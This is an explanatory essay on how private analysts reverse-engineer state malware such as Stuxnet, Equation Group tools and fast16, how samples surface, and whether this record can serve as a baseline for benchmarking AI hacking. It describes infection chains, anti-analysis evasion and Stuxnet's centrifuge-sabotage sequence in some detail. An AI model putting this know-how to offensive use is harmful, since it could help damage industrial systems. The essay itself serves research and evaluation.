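# What private researchers can learn from state malware, and whether it is enough to benchmark AI hacking

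## State malware, the people who analyse it, and the question for AI

State malware is malicious software that a government builds or commissions for espionage or sabotage. Governments rarely admit to it, so most public knowledge of it comes from private researchers who obtain copies and work out what they do. This research began to grow quickly in the summer of 2010, when VirusBlokAda, a security company in Belarus, reported Stuxnet, a worm that spread on USB sticks through an unpatched flaw in Windows. Within a few months analysts had shown that it could reprogram industrial machinery, and they came to agree that its target was the uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Antivirus companies, universities and consultants have since analysed many other such tools. One of the latest is fast16, a sabotage program from about 2005 that researchers made public only in April 2026.

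The same published analyses now interest people who test how well AI systems can hack. A tester can't say that a system matches the best human attackers without knowing how good those attackers are, and many of them work secretly for governments. The tools these attackers have lost control of are the closest thing to a public sample of their work.

### From a USB stick to a broken pump

Suppose a government wants to slow production at another country's rocket-fuel plant. Its planners begin with wiring drawings and documents that give the make of the pumps and the name of the firm that maintains them. The drawings show that a programmable logic controller (PLC) runs the cooling pumps. A PLC is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves and motors. This one has no internet connection, and engineers program it from an ordinary Windows laptop.

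The planners get in through the maintenance firm. A technician there plugs in a USB stick with a file that exploits a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix. The file installs an implant, malware that stays on the machine and carries out its operators' commands. The operators send these commands from a command server, a machine they control on the internet, and the implant sends whatever it steals back to that server. For some weeks the operators only look around. Then the technician takes the laptop to the plant, where the implant can't reach its server and has to follow instructions it already carries. It finds the programming software, checks that the PLC matches the drawings, and releases the payload, the part of the malware that does the intended spying or damage (the other parts spread it or hide it). For an hour every night the pumps run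 slightly too fast while the control room screens show the normal speed. Bearings fail, and the plant's engineers blame the pump supplier.

*W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010), a technical report by the American antivirus company Symantec, describes a scenario for Stuxnet with most of the same steps. The attackers steal design documents, build a replica of the plant's control hardware to test their code, get in through a contractor or an insider, and search for the Windows machines that engineers use to program PLCs. Symantec called this "only speculation driven by the technical features of Stuxnet". The features themselves are less speculative. The worm used four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched, and its drivers were signed with two stolen digital certificates, so they appeared to come from legitimate hardware companies. An espionage operation follows much the same steps until the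 last, when the payload copies documents or records keystrokes.

### Reading a program without its source code

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler translates it into machine instructions, and the victim's computer receives only those. Reverse engineering means finding out what a program does from its compiled form.

A line of source code might multiply the pressure by 0.1 whenever the density is above 30. Compilation turns that line into a comparison, a jump and a multiplication on numbered memory locations. The numbers 30 and 0.1 remain, in the same logical order, but the words "density" and "pressure" are lost, so the analyst has to work out from other evidence what the 30 measures. Symantec's *Fast16* relies on this kind of inference. The malware's payload starts to falsify a simulation at a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which according to Symantec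 uranium reaches only under the shock compression of an implosion device.

According to *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), compilation discards or blurs the names of variables and functions, the programmers' comments, much of the information about data types, and the visible shape of loops and conditions. Compilers also rearrange code to make it faster, for instance by copying a short function into every place that uses it. The review *SoK* (2026) explains that nobody can recover the original source with certainty, because many different source texts can produce the same instructions. In practice, decompilation aims to produce a readable program that behaves the same way.

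Malware developers leave some clues in their code by accident. *Equation Group* (2015), by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, describes modules made by the Equation Group, a set of hackers whom most observers connect with the US National Security Agency (NSA). The modules contained code names, a folder path with a Windows user name in it, and the dates the files were compiled. Kaspersky used those dates but rightly added the caution "if we are to trust" them, because a programmer can fake a date or plant a misleading word in a few seconds.

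Analysts study compiled code in two ways. In static analysis, they examine it without running it. A disassembler turns the raw bytes into a list of processor instructions, and a decompiler reconstructs something like source code. In dynamic analysis, they run the sample (their copy of the malicious file) on an isolated machine and watch what it does. They do this either automatically in a sandbox or by hand with a debugger, which can halt the program at a chosen instruction and show the contents of memory.

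*An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) examines how analysts combine static and dynamic methods. Sixteen reverse engineers re-enacted a recent job on screen. They first got an overview of the program, then scanned the parts that looked promising, and then tested specific hypotheses, going back and forth between scanning and testing until they had what they wanted. They mostly used static methods for the overview and the scanning, and dynamic ones for the tests. Much of their speed came from recognising patterns. For example, a call for a secure random number next to a lot of bit-shifting usually means encryption. The original jobs had taken from several hours to weeks. The sample is too small to show how common each habit is, but the study gives a fair picture of a craft that relies heavily on experience. Analysts can also save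 time by drawing on previous work. *On the Reverse Engineering of the Citadel Botnet* (2014), about a piece of criminal malware, describes a search for passages that Citadel's makers had taken from older programs, which spared the analysts from decoding the same code again.

Malware authors make both methods harder. They encrypt or scramble code to hinder static reading. *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (2018) describes how they responded to the spread of dynamic analysis with tricks against debuggers and sandboxes. GrayFish, the most advanced implant that Kaspersky found in the Equation Group's collection, computes a decryption key from an identifier of the victim's Windows folder, so an analyst who has the file but not that identifier cannot decrypt the next stage.

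### Who does the analysis, and what they can see

Antivirus companies have the widest view. Their products send back data, called telemetry, about suspicious files on customers' machines. Symantec used telemetry to report in *W32.Duqu* (2011) that Duqu, a spying tool closely similar to Stuxnet, had gone to a limited number of organisations, though it added that other attacks might be under way with undetected variants. Companies can also watch the traffic to an attacker's command servers, which is how Symantec had counted about 100,000 machines infected with Stuxnet by late September 2010, some 60% of them in Iran.

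Others have less data but more specialised knowledge. Ralph Langner, a German consultant on industrial control systems, worked on Stuxnet with two colleagues. He says they simply downloaded a copy, and that the analysis took three years. The CrySyS Lab at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics named Duqu and alerted Symantec to it in October 2011, according to *W32.Duqu* by Chien, OMurchu and Falliere. Citizen Lab, at the University of Toronto, looks for spyware on the phones of dissidents and journalists.

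Newer teams include Google's security researchers and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the American company SentinelOne. Researchers move between teams. According to The Hacker News (2026), Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade wrote SentinelOne's report on fast16, and Guerrero-Saade had worked for Kaspersky a decade earlier. Individuals still contribute. The blog Reversemode (2026) published its own analysis of the physics in fast16's payload in the same month.

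| Tool or group | Made public | What it did | Main analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | 2010 | Reprogrammed PLCs to damage centrifuges at Natanz | Symantec, Langner |
| Duqu | 2011 | Stole information from a few chosen organisations | CrySyS Lab, Symantec |
| Flame | 2012 | Collected documents, screenshots and sound; spread through a forged Windows update | Kaspersky, CrySyS Lab |
| Gauss | 2012 | Stole browser and banking data; carried an encrypted payload for particular machines | Kaspersky |
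| Regin | 2014 | Spied on governments, telecoms companies and researchers | Symantec, Kaspersky |
| Equation Group | 2015 | Used a family of implants, with a module that rewrites hard-drive firmware | Kaspersky |
| Pegasus | 2016 | Takes over phones; a company sells it to governments | Citizen Lab, Google |
| Operation Triangulation | 2023 | Infected iPhones through invisible messages | Kaspersky |
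| fast16 | 2026 | Falsified simulations of explosions and uranium compression | SentinelLABS, Symantec |

*The Ethics and Perils of APT Research* (Guerrero-Saade, 2015), written while its author was at Kaspersky, compares private teams with intelligence agencies. (APT, for "advanced persistent threat", is the industry's loose label for such attackers.) An agency starts from a customer's question and has experts on politics and weapons as well as computers, whereas a private team often starts from a single file with no context. Private teams seldom use human sources and have no clear legal protection, so an analyst who logs in to an attacker's command server, even with a password found in the sample, may be committing a crime. Some agencies can also intercept data as it travels across the world, which private researchers cannot do. SecurityWeek reports that Kaspersky suspects ProjectSauron,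 another espionage group, of having this ability and not needing access to the computers at either end.

Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation, a former adviser at the US Department of Defense, rates the private teams much higher. In *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Attacks* (2017), Romanosky judges their techniques to be as sophisticated as those of US intelligence agencies, and perhaps sometimes more so, and notes that secrecy rules slow private teams down less. The blog CyberSecPolitics (2019) went further, declaring that Google and the security firms FireEye and CrowdStrike are better at attribution (judging who built or used a tool) than the US government will ever be.

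Romanosky and Guerrero-Saade may both be right, because Romanosky is writing about investigating other people's intrusions. An agency that wants to know how good its own hackers are does not need forensics, because it has their source code, their test results and a list of the operations that failed.

### What a test of AI hacking needs to know

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A score is hard to interpret without a comparison, which is usually a human baseline, meaning the time, skill or money people need to do the same task. Testers can pay students or professional penetration testers to take the test, but they cannot hire a serving government hacking unit. To measure an AI system against elite state capability, meaning what the best-resourced units can do in planning, intelligence, testing and stealth as well as in code, they must either get classified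 access or infer the standard from what outsiders have recovered. Whether the public evidence is good enough depends on what the testers want to establish.

The least demanding use requires only that outsiders can explain a tool they hold. A tester might give a model a compiled payload, ask what it does, and mark the answer against the published analysis. This risks contamination, since a model that has read the analysis can recall the answer. Outsiders seem to have a strong record of explaining such tools, but Stuxnet shows a limit. By the end of September 2010, Symantec had extracted all the code that the worm puts on PLCs but still did not know its target, and it asked experts in this kind of programming to get in touch. The code sets an address to a number, and nothing in it shows whether a pump, a centrifuge or a conveyor belt is at that address. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013)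 separates three layers in such an attack: the ordinary computers, the control system and the physical equipment. Identifying the target required knowledge of the physical equipment. Analysis of the code could recover what the attackers meant to do and how, but Langner thought the actual damage at Natanz unclear, because nobody outside knew how many controllers the worm had infected.

A tester who treats the published cases as typical of what states can do is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that outsiders know the whole arsenal. The analysts do not claim this. Kaspersky had samples from only four major versions of one Equation Group implant, the latest numbered 13, and concluded that it was probably seeing a small part of the group's activity. It counted a little over 500 victims, but an apparent infection counter in some of the modules suggested about 2,000 new infections a month in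 2008, if the counter rose evenly. Even knowledge of Stuxnet was incomplete for years. Symantec had collected 3,280 samples by February 2011, all from three variants, and *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, later described an older version with a different method of attack. Symantec does not know whether fast16 has a modern successor.

*A tale of two cybers*, a study of 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, argues that security firms look at only some threats and publish reports on only some of those, chosen partly to attract customers. It argues that attacks on activists go unreported as a result, while firms favour novel techniques and prominent victims. This bias matters less for elite state tools, which firms would want to publicise. But Guerrero-Saade says that companies sometimes drop sensitive investigations under government pressure.

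Calling a model faster or cheaper than a state team assumes that outsiders know what it took to build and use the state's tool. Symantec estimated from the finished code that Stuxnet's core team was five to ten people working for six months. The estimate left out managers, quality testers, whoever ran the command server and whoever built the replica of the target's equipment. If a tester gives a model the plant's drawings and a working PLC, and the model writes a payload in an afternoon, that time shouldn't be compared with the six months, because the state team had to obtain the drawings first and no outsider knows how long that took.

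## How samples reach outsiders, how late, and which never do

Researchers can analyze a tool only after its makers lose control of a copy, which mostly happens by accident. A computer crashes and its owner complains, somebody uploads an odd file to a website, or an analyst hunting for one program finds another. Each route exposes only some kinds of tools, so the public cases are a skewed sample of what states have built, and most are years old when they become public.

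### A customer's call for help

Stuxnet came to light because Windows machines in Iran kept crashing. Sergey Ulasen, who worked at VirusBlokAda in 2010, told the story to Eugene Kaspersky in *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (2011), just after joining Kaspersky's Russian company. A customer had reported blue screens and reboots with no obvious cause. Ulasen first suspected a bad configuration or clashing programs, then heard that freshly installed machines on the same network had the same trouble. He spent a Saturday on the phone with the Iranian partner who reported the problem, who was also a friend, but they couldn't find the cause. On Monday Ulasen connected to an infected machine remotely and, after a good deal of work, found the malware.

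VirusBlokAda wrote to Microsoft and to the hardware maker Realtek but got no proper reply from either, so Ulasen posted details on the company's website and on a security forum. The announcement was online by 15 July 2010, when the US government visited the site for CISA's advisory *USB Malware Targeting Siemens Control Software*. Andreas Marx of the testing firm AV-Test then put Ulasen in touch with Microsoft's security team, which started work at once. Ulasen admits that VirusBlokAda lacked the resources for a thorough analysis. The case might have remained an unsolved support ticket if the customer had been less persistent or had not been a friend.

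When a victim calls for help, researchers get a live infected machine and a person who can say what the machine is used for. But victims don't call about tools that cause no trouble, and spies try hard to cause none. Even a tool that causes trouble can go unidentified. According to McDonald and colleagues, Stuxnet 0.5, an early version, crashed Windows on purpose 20 days after installation to force a reboot, yet nobody publicly identified it until 2013.

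Sometimes the victim already knows about the intrusion. The Belgian cryptographer Jean-Jacques Quisquater announced in February 2014 that his computer had been hacked. Kaspersky (2014) obtained samples from the case and matched them to Regin.

### Looking for Wiper, finding Flame

In April 2012 news stories described malware, which the press called Wiper, that was shutting down computers at Iranian businesses. Nobody had a sample, and many people doubted that it existed. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, asked Kaspersky to investigate, as the agency's cybersecurity coordinator Marco Obiso confirmed in GBH's *Flame Virus Fuels Political Heat Over Cyber Threats* (2012). According to Kaspersky's *What was that Wiper thing?*, after several weeks the analysts had found nothing that resembled Wiper, but they had found Flame, and they later found Gauss. The CrySyS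 Lab and an Iranian response team also described Flame, under other names.

Flame's modules came to about 20 megabytes, and Kaspersky's *The Flame* suggests that this size helped it go unnoticed, because analysts expected malware to be small. The operators infected a few dozen machines at a time, looked through what they had stolen, and removed Flame from the machines that didn't interest them, using a module that erased every trace. The remaining copies were therefore on machines they had decided to keep infected.

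Wiper left much less behind, because it destroyed disks so thoroughly that investigators could not trace the attack. In August 2012 Kaspersky published a study of disk images from the wrecked machines. It was able to describe the pattern in which Wiper overwrote data, but not to identify the program. A tool that destroys itself along with its target may never enter anyone's collection, whereas a spying tool has to stay on the machine to be useful, which gives outsiders more time to find it. Sabotage is therefore probably underrepresented in the public record.

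### Telemetry, and a machine that attracted everyone

An antivirus product checks files against signatures, which are patterns typical of known malware. When a file matches, the product may upload the file itself to the antivirus company, which can then look for malware related to a tool it has already identified.

Kaspersky's investigation of the Equation Group started from a single computer at a research institution in the Middle East. Its analysts called the computer the "Magnet of Threats" because at least five separate groups had infected it, including the makers of Regin. While studying the Regin infection, they found a module that didn't match Regin or any of the other malware. It was part of EquationDrug, one of the Equation Group's main spying platforms. The analysts then searched for statistically similar code and for programs that contacted the same command servers, which led them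 to the rest of the family, with GrayFish among the last. They would probably have missed the first module if they hadn't been examining the machine for Regin, which they already knew about.

Telemetry can reveal an attack without giving researchers a sample, sometimes because the security product blocked the attack. In March 2013 a Kaspersky product stopped an attack on a customer who was reading an online forum. The attack used an unknown exploit against the Tor Browser, and the company never recovered it. Later attacks used Java exploits to fetch a second program from a server, but the address did not respond when analysts tried it. The address may have been dead, or the server may have responded only to chosen victims.

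A more serious gap is that attackers can design malware to avoid security firms' customers, whose machines are the ones that report back to those firms. Before it spreads, fast16 checks for 18 registry keys that belong to security products and stops if it finds one, unless an operator forces it to continue. SentinelLABS thinks the list reflects the products the operators expected in their target networks.

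### Intruders at the security company

Kaspersky has also found apparently state-sponsored malware on its own network. In *Here's to Aggressive Detection of Maliciousness*, Eugene Kaspersky (2017) says the company discovered the attack, which it named Duqu 2.0, in 2015. He says it then audited its own source code and updates and found no sign of tampering. In *More on Kaspersky and the Stolen NSA Attack Tools*, Schneier (2017) quotes press reports that Israeli intelligence had been inside the company's systems and that the company noticed in 2015. The dates suggest that both accounts describe the same intrusion.

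In June 2023 the company announced another case, Operation Triangulation. It had noticed suspicious traffic from several employees' iPhones on its office Wi-Fi, and the oldest traces of infection went back to 2019.

An attack on a security company's own staff is close to ideal for its researchers because they control the network logs and can ask colleagues to hand over their devices. When the victim is a customer, privacy rules limit what they can collect, as the company complained in its Flame report. But this route exposes only attackers who are willing to target a security company's staff.

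### Upload sites, command servers and old collections

Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, a website that runs it through dozens of antivirus engines and makes it available to researchers. Researchers get many files this way, but with almost no context. They may not know whose computer a file came from or whether the uploader thought it mattered. Somebody uploaded the main component of fast16 nearly a decade before its discovery, and when SentinelLABS published its report, only one engine classed the file as malicious, with little confidence. Similarly, someone submitted Stuxnet 0.5 to a public scanning service in November 2007, before its discovery.

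Command servers can give researchers evidence of malware they have no sample of. Researchers can sometimes take over a domain name that an implant contacts and point it at their own machine, so that infected computers connect to them instead. This is called sinkholing. In early 2015, Kaspersky controlled a couple of dozen of the Equation Group's more than 300 domains. One of them was receiving connections from many computers in China that identified themselves as Macs and behaved as if infected with DoubleFantasy, an implant the group used to check whether a victim was of interest. Kaspersky's analysts inferred that a Mac version existed, though every sample they had was for Windows.

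A captured server can show where the victims are without providing a copy of the malware. It also has to be captured in time. Stuxnet 0.5 stopped contacting its servers after 11 January 2009, and by 2013 all four of its domains were unavailable or controlled by someone unrelated.

Old malware collections are the slowest route, and fast16 was found in one. SentinelLABS had noticed that several of the most advanced spying tools, including Flame and ProjectSauron, contained an engine for Lua, a scripting language that lets programmers change part of a program without recompiling all of it. The team wondered whether these tools had a common source and looked for the earliest example. Compiled Lua scripts begin with the same four bytes, so the analysts could search collections of mid-2000s malware for those bytes.

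The researchers found no shared origin, but they did find svcmgmt.exe, which looked like a routine Windows service program. It contained a file path left over from the build that named a driver called fast16. That led them to a second file, fast16.sys, which carries out the sabotage. The name was already known from a list of drivers in NSA files that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. The NSA used the list to warn its operators about other hackers' tools, and the entry for fast16 contained the words "nothing to see here".

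A search like this can recover collected tools that nobody understood, but only if the analyst knows what to look for. If the makers of fast16 had written the carrier without Lua, this search would have missed it.

### Years between building and disclosure

The table gives the detection lag for tools with usable dates, from the first known build or use to the first public report that identified the tool. Lags are counted in calendar months where the month is known.

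| Tool | First known build or use | Made public | Detection lag | How outsiders came to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet 1.x | June 2009 (build date) | July 2010 | 1 year 1 month | Customer's complaint |
| Flame | February 2010 (use) | May 2012 | 2 years 3 months | Search for Wiper |
| Operation Triangulation | 2019 (traces of infection) | June 2023 | About 4 years | Company's own Wi-Fi |
| Slingshot | 2012 or earlier (use) | March 2018 | At least 6 years | Kaspersky's work in the Middle East |
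| Fanny (Equation Group) | July 2008 (build date) | February 2015 | 6 years 7 months | Search for relatives of EquationDrug |
| GrayFish (Equation Group) | February 2008 (build date) | February 2015 | 7 years | Search for relatives of EquationDrug |
| Stuxnet 0.5 | November 2005 (server registration) | February 2013 | 7 years 3 months | Old sample from a scanning service |
| EquationLaser (Equation Group) | About 2001 (use) | February 2015 | About 14 years | Search for relatives of EquationDrug |
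| fast16 | June 2005 (build date) | April 2026 | 20 years 10 months | Search of old collections |

The median lag is about six and a half years, but nine tools, three of them from one group, are too few to say much about a typical case. The dates are also uncertain. Flame's makers stamped its files with false years such as 1992 and 1995. Most of the build dates in Stuxnet 0.5 point to about 2001, but McDonald and colleagues distrusted them, so the table uses the date on which someone registered its command servers. A server may be ready long before the malware is, so the lag for that version could be as short as five years and three months, counted from its upload. Flame's lag could instead be longer, at about four years, because SentinelLABS dates its earliest samples to about 2008, three years after fast16.

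For part of this time outsiders already had the file. Kaspersky first saw and blocked Fanny, a worm that maps networks with no internet connection, in December 2008, five months after its apparent build date. Another six years and two months passed before the company described it as part of the Equation Group's arsenal. Stuxnet 0.5 went unrecognised for more than five years after its upload, and fast16 for nearly ten. In these cases recognising that a file mattered was the slow step, and better searching could have shortened it.

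The table understates the true lag because it omits tools that nobody has found. Suppose states built ten tools in 2016, and outsiders find five of them after two years and the other five after fifteen. A table drawn up in 2026 would show only the first five, with an average lag of two years. The real average would be eight and a half years, but nobody could calculate it before 2031. Some tools would never appear in the table. Wiper has no usable start date because nobody has a sample, and McDonald and colleagues knew of other Stuxnet versions that they thought might be "next to impossible" to obtain. The bias is worst for recent tools. Any tool built in 2022 that is already public must have a lag of four years or less, even if others stay hidden much longer.

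### What firms choose to publish

A security company that finds a tool still has to decide whether to write about it. *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, measures the bias in that choice. Its sample has 629 company reports and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the company reports (13%) discuss attacks on civil society, and 22 make them the main subject. Eight track the use of commercial spyware.

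The case studies suggest that firms sometimes leave out what they have seen. Citizen Lab found that 21% of the targets in one phishing campaign linked to APT28, a Russian military hacking group, were in civil society. Only 15 of the 57 company reports on APT28 mention such targets. In another case, Trend Micro listed a web address containing the words "tibetnews" among the technical traces of an attack, but named only government, healthcare, transport and technology victims. All three case studies come from Citizen Lab, which Deibert directs, and the authors acknowledge that independent centres have a bias of their own and that they cannot prove from their data why firms omit these victims.

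Firms attributed 88% of the campaigns in the paper's set to China, Russia or Iran. Because that figure covers only attacks on civil society, 40 attributions in all, it is weak evidence that Western companies protect Western governments, and we can learn little from it about tools like Stuxnet. American companies have published on tools that probably came from their own side. Symantec wrote about Stuxnet, and SentinelOne wrote about fast16, which may be American according to SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*. We don't know how many such reports were written but never published.

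Kaspersky's company has been accused of the reverse, investigating American operations and sparing Russian ones. Eugene Kaspersky (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Making Up a Sensation*, replied that the American firm FireEye had already published good research on Sofacy, another name for APT28, so a second report "made no sense". He said the company had warned its customers and was still studying the group. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that a firm's publications are a poor guide to what it knows.

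### Slingshot and the counterterrorism objection

On 9 March 2018 Kaspersky described Slingshot, a spying campaign that had broken into routers in Africa and the Middle East to reach the computers connected to them. Kaspersky did not attribute the campaign to a country. Current and former US intelligence officials then told the trade publication CyberScoop that Slingshot was an American military operation against ISIS and al-Qaeda, whose members used infected computers in internet cafés. CyberScoop's *Kaspersky’s ‘Slingshot’ report burned an ISIS-focused intelligence operation* reports that they feared the disclosure would end a valuable source of intelligence and put soldiers' lives at risk. A former official said the disclosure had probably already forced the US to abandon some of the operation's infrastructure.

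In CyberScoop's *Eugene Kaspersky defends publishing ‘Slingshot’ report*, the chief executive compares his product to an X-ray machine that rings for any gun, whether a terrorist or a policeman is carrying it. This is a good argument for detecting Slingshot, because a product that ignored friendly governments' malware would need a list of friendly governments, and because people who had nothing to do with ISIS also used those cafés. It is a weaker argument for publishing, a separate decision that he did not address. A senior US official thought the analysts must have known what they had. A source close to the company said that some analysts may have suspected an English-speaking alliance was behind it but could not be sure from technical evidence. Outside researchers disagreed, and some argued that counterterrorism should be off limits.

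If more firms accepted that limit, the public record would lose tools of the kind a benchmark needs. Operators also usually stop using a tool once they read about it. The former official described the standard procedure as "kill it all with fire". The tools outsiders can study in detail are therefore mostly ones that operators have retired or soon will.

### The NSA files and the American bans

In October 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky software to find and steal classified files from the home computer of someone who worked for the NSA. Kaspersky's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* gives the company's version. Kaspersky was already investigating the Equation Group and had sent out trial signatures for its malware. On 11 September 2014 these signatures began to flag files on a computer in the Baltimore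 area. The product automatically uploaded the suspicious files, including an archive that held malware, what looked like its source code, and four documents with classification markings. An analyst told Eugene Kaspersky about the archive, and he ordered it deleted. The company kept only the executable malware and later made such deletions a rule.

The company also found that the user had installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office with a backdoor in it, so other people could have taken the files. Fortune (2017) reports that the company said no third party had seen the code and denied that its products searched for keywords. Schneier quotes reports that Israeli intelligence gave the NSA screenshots and other evidence of a Kremlin campaign. The two accounts could both be true, since Russian spies could have exploited the product without the company's help. Neither is easy to check, because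 the press relied on anonymous officials and the company investigated itself after deleting the central piece of evidence.

The deletion was a loss for research, whoever is right, because source code with its comments and names intact would have settled many questions that analysts otherwise have to answer by inference. Deleting it was probably the only safe choice for a company in that position, so outsiders may discard even the best material when it reaches them.

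The US government removed Kaspersky products from its own systems in 2017, and in June 2024 it banned their sale to anyone in the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) argues that Russian law could force the company to hand over customers' data, and that its products could install malware or withhold updates. It also accuses parts of the company of cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities. Kaspersky has consistently denied wrongdoing and challenged the earlier federal ban in court. After the 2024 ban, it said its American business was no longer viable and, according to International Trade Insights (2024), that it would start closing its US operations on 20 July.

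Kaspersky has analysed so many of the known tools that what the public learns about Western ones depends partly on which computers the company can see. Because of the sales ban, it has lost most of its view of American computers, such as the one in Baltimore. It loses less in Iran, Russia, Syria and Afghanistan, where it had found Equation Group victims, because the ban does not apply there.

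## Working out what a sabotage payload does: Stuxnet

Outside researchers spent three years analyzing Stuxnet and published their findings as they went, so their reports show which conclusions came from the code, which required expertise in uranium enrichment, and which were guesses.

### Getting to a computer with no network

The computers that engineers use to program PLCs are often offline, so Stuxnet had to travel most of the way by itself. One of its four zero-days, a flaw in how Windows handles shortcut files, started the malware from a USB stick. Another attacked the print service on other machines on the local network, and the remaining two gave the malware full control of a machine it had already entered. According to Symantec, the security magazine *Hakin9* had described the printing flaw in April 2009, two months before the attackers built the first version of Stuxnet that used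 it, and Microsoft did not patch it until September 2010.

The two stolen certificates belonged to Realtek and JMicron, hardware companies located near each other. Symantec guessed that a thief might have physically entered both.

The worm also copied itself into Step 7 projects. Step 7 is the Siemens program that engineers use to write software for a PLC, and a project is the set of files for one installation. Opening an infected project was enough to infect the computer, so the worm could spread when engineers shared projects.

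Each copy of Stuxnet carried a record of the machines that it and its ancestors had infected, with names and times. Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. One of the ten came only twelve hours after the attackers compiled the file. The records were better evidence about the target than Iran's large share of the infected machines, but they didn't show which machinery the attackers were after.

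### The library between engineer and controller

Step 7 communicates with a PLC through a library, a file of ready-made functions that other programs can call. Stuxnet renamed the original library and put its own in its place. The replacement passed calls to 93 of the original's 109 functions straight through and intercepted calls to the other 16, including those that read, write and list the blocks of code on the PLC.

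A PLC runs its main block over and over. When an engineer wrote a new main block to the PLC, the false library added malicious instructions at the start. When the engineer read the block back, the library displayed a copy without them. It also left Stuxnet's own blocks out of any list of blocks, so anyone who checked the PLC from an infected laptop would have found nothing wrong. Langner points out that on the Windows side, a simple search for the renamed file would have exposed the disguise.

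Analysts could work all of this out from the code, because they could compare the two libraries function by function and test the fake one on their own PLC. Symantec reported the hidden PLC code on 6 August 2010, about three weeks after Stuxnet became public.

### Two numbers and a Dutch expert

Stuxnet carries three sets of PLC code, which Symantec called sequences A, B and C. Sequences A and B do nearly the same thing to the S7-315, a small Siemens PLC. Sequence C is for the larger S7-417.

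Before it infects an S7-315, Stuxnet reads the PLC's configuration. It requires a particular communications module for Profibus, a standard network that links PLCs to motors, valves and sensors. It then counts how often two hexadecimal numbers, 7050 and 9500, occur and goes ahead only if it finds at least 33 in total. The analysts could see this test but didn't know what the numbers stood for.

The answer came from outside Symantec, whose November 2010 blog post *Stuxnet breakthrough* thanks "a Dutch Profibus expert" for answering its call for help. The numbers appear to be product identifiers, which an industry body assigns to each type of Profibus device. They belong to two frequency converters, power supplies that control a motor's speed by changing the frequency of the current. Fararo Paya in Tehran made one and Vacon in Finland made the other. In eWeek's *New Stuxnet Details May Shed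 Light on True Target*, Eric Chien of Symantec describes the team as "far from experts in industrial control systems" and asks readers what else runs at the frequencies in the code.

Once the analysts knew that the commands went to frequency converters, they could read the attack step by step:

1. The code watches the converters' reports and counts those that show a frequency between 807 and 1,210 hertz (cycles per second), up to 60 a minute. The counter starts at 1,187,136 and has to reach 2,299,104. At 60 a minute this takes 18,533 minutes, or just under 13 days.
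2. It waits two more hours.
3. It sets the converters' maximum frequency to 1,410 hertz and commands them to run at full speed. This phase lasts 15 minutes, and then normal operation resumes.
4. The counter starts again, this time from zero, so the next wait is about 27 days.
5. The code sets the frequency to 2 hertz and then to 1,064 hertz. This phase lasts 50 minutes.
6. After another 27 days the cycle returns to 1,410 hertz, and the two phases keep alternating.

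These frequencies are for sequence A, the version for plants with mostly Vacon converters. While the code sends its commands, it suspends the plant's own program on the PLC, including a routine that runs every tenth of a second and might otherwise shut the machinery down safely.

### What spins at 1,064 hertz

Frequency converters also drive pumps, fans and many other machines. In November 2010, Albright and Stricker warned in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* that the converters alone were not enough to identify Iran's centrifuge plants as the target. Both worked at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that studies nuclear proliferation.

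A gas centrifuge contains a thin rotor that spins uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous uranium compound. Molecules with the heavier uranium-238 collect near the wall, which leaves the gas closer to the middle slightly richer in uranium-235, the kind needed for reactors and bombs. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant pipes many together in a cascade. At Natanz, Iran arranged its first-generation centrifuges, called IR-1s, in cascades of 164, with 18 cascades in a module.

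In December, the Institute's Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) made the connection in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* by comparing the commanded frequencies with what officials had told them about the IR-1. In mid-2008, two years before anyone had heard of Stuxnet, an official from a government that follows Iran's programme had said that the IR-1's nominal frequency was 1,064 hertz, exactly the number in the code. A second official, close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gave 1,065. Langner cites the 2004 confession of the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan for a speed of 63,000 revolutions a minute, which is 1,050 hertz.

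The highest frequency, 1,410 hertz, fits as well. An IR-1 rotor is about 10 centimetres across, so its circumference is about 0.314 metres. Multiplying that by the frequency gives a wall speed of 443 metres a second, which is within the range of 440 to 450 that Albright and colleagues give as the limit for the rotor's aluminium.

The rotors may never have got that fast. The code sets the converters to speed up by 0.3525 hertz each second, which adds 317 hertz in 15 minutes. A centrifuge that starts at 1,064 hertz would reach 1,381. According to an official close to the IAEA, Iran often ran its machines at only 1,007 hertz to limit breakages, and from there they would reach 1,324. Albright and colleagues note that the rotors might break anyway, because on the way up they could pass a speed at which they vibrate violently. In the phase that orders a drop to 2 hertz, the machines might slow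 by less than 200 hertz before the time ran out. The effect on the rotors depended on the converters and the metal as well as on the commands in the code.

The threshold of 33 converters is harder to interpret. Albright and colleagues expected each cascade to have at least two, so 33 would serve up to about 16 cascades, nearly a whole module. Langner thinks every centrifuge had its own converter. The code handles up to six network segments with 31 converters each, 186 in all, enough for the 164 centrifuges of one cascade. The converter count is compatible with both readings, which differ by a factor of more than ten in how many centrifuges one infected PLC could damage. Nobody outside Iran could check which was right, because Iran had not declared its converters to the IAEA and the Institute found no confirmation that Natanz used either make.

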